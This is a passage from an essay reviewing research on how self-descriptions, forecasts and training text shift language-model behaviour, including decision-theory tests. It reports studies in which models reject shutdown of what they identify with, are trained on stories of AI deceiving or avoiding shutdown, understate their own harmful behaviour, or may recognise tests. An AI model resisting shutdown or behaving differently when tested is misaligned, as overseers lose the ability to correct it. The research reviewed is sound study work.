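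In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of five answers: its weights (the stored numbers), the running process, its family of models, its goal, or its preferences. Each copy learned its answer from 1,200 short dialogues. They removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment, so the dialogues could include the statement that the model ends when its weights no longer exist, but not that this would be bad.

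They then described a maintainer who proposes to end one of the five things and leave the rest alone. The copies rejected the proposal more often when it concerned the thing they had learned to identify with, by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. Across this test and a second one, in which the models ranked what to carry over to a new deployment, 72 of 75 comparisons moved in the predicted direction. Of 20 averages for things the copies had not learned to identify with, 14 fell, so the copies did not simply become more protective of everything. Copies that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time when an identical deployment would take over the work, compared with 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model.

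These statements don't predict any acts, so they can't turn out true or false as an announced prediction can. But they show that a description can change behaviour through what it implies as well as what it states. A developer who tells a model something about itself therefore can't infer the effect from the wording and has to measure it.

Training data can also describe AI systems in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI deceives people, seeks power or avoids shutdown in one model's documents and behaves well in the other's. The researchers then told all four models that they were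 AI assistants and gave them 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad option. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

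As forecasts, the favourable documents were mostly accurate, since the model chose the good option 91% of the time when the documents matched the questions. The unfavourable documents were right only 51% of the time, and they had no effect on questions they didn't cover.

Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the input also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on favourable documents chose the bad option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on unfavourable documents now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove, though the result could look like a contrarian reaction. Some other ways of adding unfavourable documents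 did cause a lasting increase in bad choices.

### Mostly conforming, but not by much

In these experiments, the models' behaviour generally moved towards the description, and none of the experiments found models that systematically did the opposite. This suggests that the systems are conforming rather than contrarian, but the evidence is indirect because a model could absorb a description of its character and still react differently to the sentence "you will now refuse".

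The shifts are also too small to produce full conformers. Suppose the second model from the procedure refuses 60% of the time with no announcement. An announcement of refusal raises this to 80%, and an announcement of compliance lowers it to 40%. Each shift is 20 points, near the top of the range for beliefs in a prompt. The forecast "will refuse" is then right 80% of the time and "will comply" 60% of the time, so a predictor that must be 95% accurate can use neither. For many requests, only one announcement would be true. For example, a model thoroughly trained to refuse help with weapons will probably refuse whatever anyone announces.

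In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models in a prisoner's dilemma how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 70% of runs, and never at 100%. Three models cooperated in some runs when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, although they almost never cooperated when the prompt didn't mention similarity.

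A similarity score isn't a forecast of the model's act, and a model that expects its partner to act as it does has a reason to respond to the score. Kundu and colleagues also took only ten samples per condition. Still, someone who tested Claude Haiku 4.5 only at 0% and 100% would have concluded that it ignored the score, so a developer who announces odds should also test figures in the middle. Three models responded to the mere existence of a score, which suggests that the words "we have a forecast of what you will do" may affect a model's behavior even if the forecast isn't disclosed.

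### When several announcements would each come true

When "will refuse" and "will comply" would each be accurate if announced, as in the invented example with 1,000 runs, whoever picks the announcement in effect picks the behaviour. The developer therefore has to choose on grounds other than accuracy, such as which act is safer, and ought to take responsibility for the result as if the announcement had been an instruction.

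Anyone else who can write to the model has the same power. In the example, a user who types "you will comply with this request" raises compliance from 38% to 96% and can then point out that the forecast was correct. The user needn't know anything about the model to be right that often. So when a model conforms to the forecasts it is shown, their accuracy is no evidence of the predictor's skill. A fairer test is to hide the forecasts from the model and compare them with what it does when it isn't shown one. A predictor that always wrote "will refuse" would then be right 62% of the time.

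Published forecasts can have the same kind of effect more slowly, because a report that AI systems will behave badly may end up in later models' training data. Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that this does modest harm, at least at the scale they tested, and that favourable accounts have a much larger effect.

### How well models forecast themselves

A developer could also skip the sampling and ask the model what it will do. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in an influential early paper, *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict a property of their answer to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, then ran the models on the prompt to check. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

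To test whether the models had special access to themselves, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of a weaker model, Llama 70B. Llama still predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. The advantage did not extend to harder tasks, such as forecasting features of a long story.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a similar advantage without special training. Among other tasks, models predicted a particular word of their coming answer and the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma only after reasoning at length. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

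The most thorough recent study, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to estimate their rates of behaviour across many situations instead of predicting single answers. One such rate was how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, measured separately for each school or university subject. They ran nine tests on twelve model set-ups and scored the estimates by their correlation with the actual rates, which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for none.

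| Who or what supplies the estimate | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, with the same questions | 0.35 |
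| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's predictions about itself were no more accurate than its predictions about AI systems in general, and other models' predictions about themselves matched its behaviour at least as well. When the question named the model, its estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent. Larger models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did not do detectably better, although the margin of error does not rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar warn that they could not tell whether models recognised the tests, so the very low rates of bad behaviour in some of the larger models might not carry over to actual use.

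These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a model can get better at predicting its next answer without learning more about how it tends to behave. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its correlation for general rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

### When learning the forecast changes the behaviour

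Blandfort and Pawar also tried directly teaching models how often they answer yes. In training, they showed a model a few yes-or-no questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes. The correct response was the model's own measured figure. They then tested the model on new kinds of question and measured how much more readily it agreed that it would do something when agreeing meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no".

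| Model | Correlation of self-forecast with behaviour, before | After | Change in the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 4 points |

Training improved the forecasts but also changed the models' behaviour, so the record each model learned described a slightly different model. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and it has the same structure as a visible prediction. A record is self-consistent if a model trained on it then behaves as the record describes. Gemma came close after one round because its behaviour hardly changed. For Llama, a developer might have to measure the new behaviour, train the original model on the new record, and repeat this until the record matches the resulting behaviour, which is not guaranteed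 to happen.

In most of these studies, the model forecasts its behavior in one conversation and acts in another, so the forecast isn't in its input when it acts. But if a user asks a model whether it will help and then makes the request in the same conversation, the model's forecast is in its input when it responds to the request. A developer who wants to rely on such answers has to sample the forecast and the action in the same conversation.

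### What models answer about Newcomb's problem

Several people have given language models decision problems like those in this literature. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the largest collection, DTBench. It contains 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmark results. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. Random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 ask for the model's own view. Kundu and colleagues reproduce one question with transparent boxes, about whether an agent named Alice should wear a sleep mask, the blindfold that a follower of EDT would pay for.

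Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models lean more towards EDT and away from CDT, and Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic saw the same trend when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. Informal tests gave similar results. In *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all took one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, jacktlab got similar answers but cautions that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons.

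These results don't show what the models would do with transparent boxes or in Parfit's hitchhiker, where EDT and FDT recommend different acts. The overall DTBench score rarely separates the two theories. Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, leaving out some that also tested other things. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them. Ordinary EDT differs from the updateless theories on only two, so at most two questions give any hint that Opus 4.7 might leave the $1,000 behind.

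Models answer more clearly when asked directly which decision theory they prefer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in 100 out of 100 runs. A model that acted on this preference would take only the full box in transparent Newcomb and would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. But these are again self-reports, and the behavior can be tested by showing models the full box in the prompt and counting how often they take only that box.

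The same post shows how easily training can change such views. Its main experiment trained the model Kimi K2.6 in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Training scored each run in a group of 16 against the other 15 and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If half the runs cooperate, a cooperating run meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and scores about −0.07 on average, while a defecting run meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and scores about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection and the causal reasoning that leads to it, even though every copy would score higher if all cooperated than if all defected.

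After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory when asked in the abstract. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. The set-up was artificial, and nobody knows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Still, a predictor's forecast could be wrong after training if it was based on samples from before.

### A learning agent whose policy the predictor reads

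Language models' answers to Newcomb's problem come from the text they were trained on. Researchers can also build an agent that calculates its choice, and let the predictor read its policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues did this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) with a small reinforcement learning agent, a program that chooses actions to earn as much reward as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents assume that their surroundings respond to their actions, not to their policy. This agent compares whole policies by their expected reward in the worst case it considers possible.

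In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking one box. The predictor reads *p* and forecasts one-boxing with probability

*p* × (2α − 1) + (1 − α),

where α is its accuracy. If α is 1, it forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and if α is 0.5, it ignores *p* altogether. Each increase in *p* makes the $10 more likely but gives up some chance of the $1. The agent's average reward changes by 10 × (2α − 1) − 1 dollars as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent in fact switched from two boxes to one at that point.

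This shows that a program can handle a predictor that responds to its policy, but the test was easy. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, α, so it had nothing to learn. The box was also opaque. If the box were transparent and the predictor predicted the agent's response to a full box, the best policy for α above about 0.53 would be to leave the $1 when the box held the $10 and take the $1 when it was empty.

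That version would be a more interesting test, because the agent would have to keep to its policy after seeing the money. Its rule for learning from observations seems suited to this. When an observation rules out a possible course of events, the agent carries forward the value it assigned to that course as a fixed sum, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. The agent made no such updates in the Newcomb test, so the rule wasn't tested there.

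### People who think an AI has predicted them

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied the reverse case, in which people face a supposed AI predictor. Their four studies, with 1,305 participants, mostly used a small Newcomb problem with $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other. They falsely told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and did not say what it had predicted, how accurate it was, or what was in the second box.

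In the first study, 41% of participants took one box when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had set the contents. In the second, 42% to 45% took one box with an AI and 15% with a random process. Across both studies, believing that an AI had made a prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the certain dollar by 3.39.

The last study comes closest to a visible prediction. Participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For some, the AI always predicted one box, and for others always two. Participants never saw a prediction before choosing, but by the later rounds an attentive player could have guessed it. When the AI kept predicting two boxes, one-boxing declined, though 31% still took one box in the last round and got nothing. When it kept predicting one box, one-boxing held steady, although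 a player who noticed the pattern could have taken both and earned an extra dollar. As a result, the accuracy of the fixed predictions rose from 51% to 59%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.
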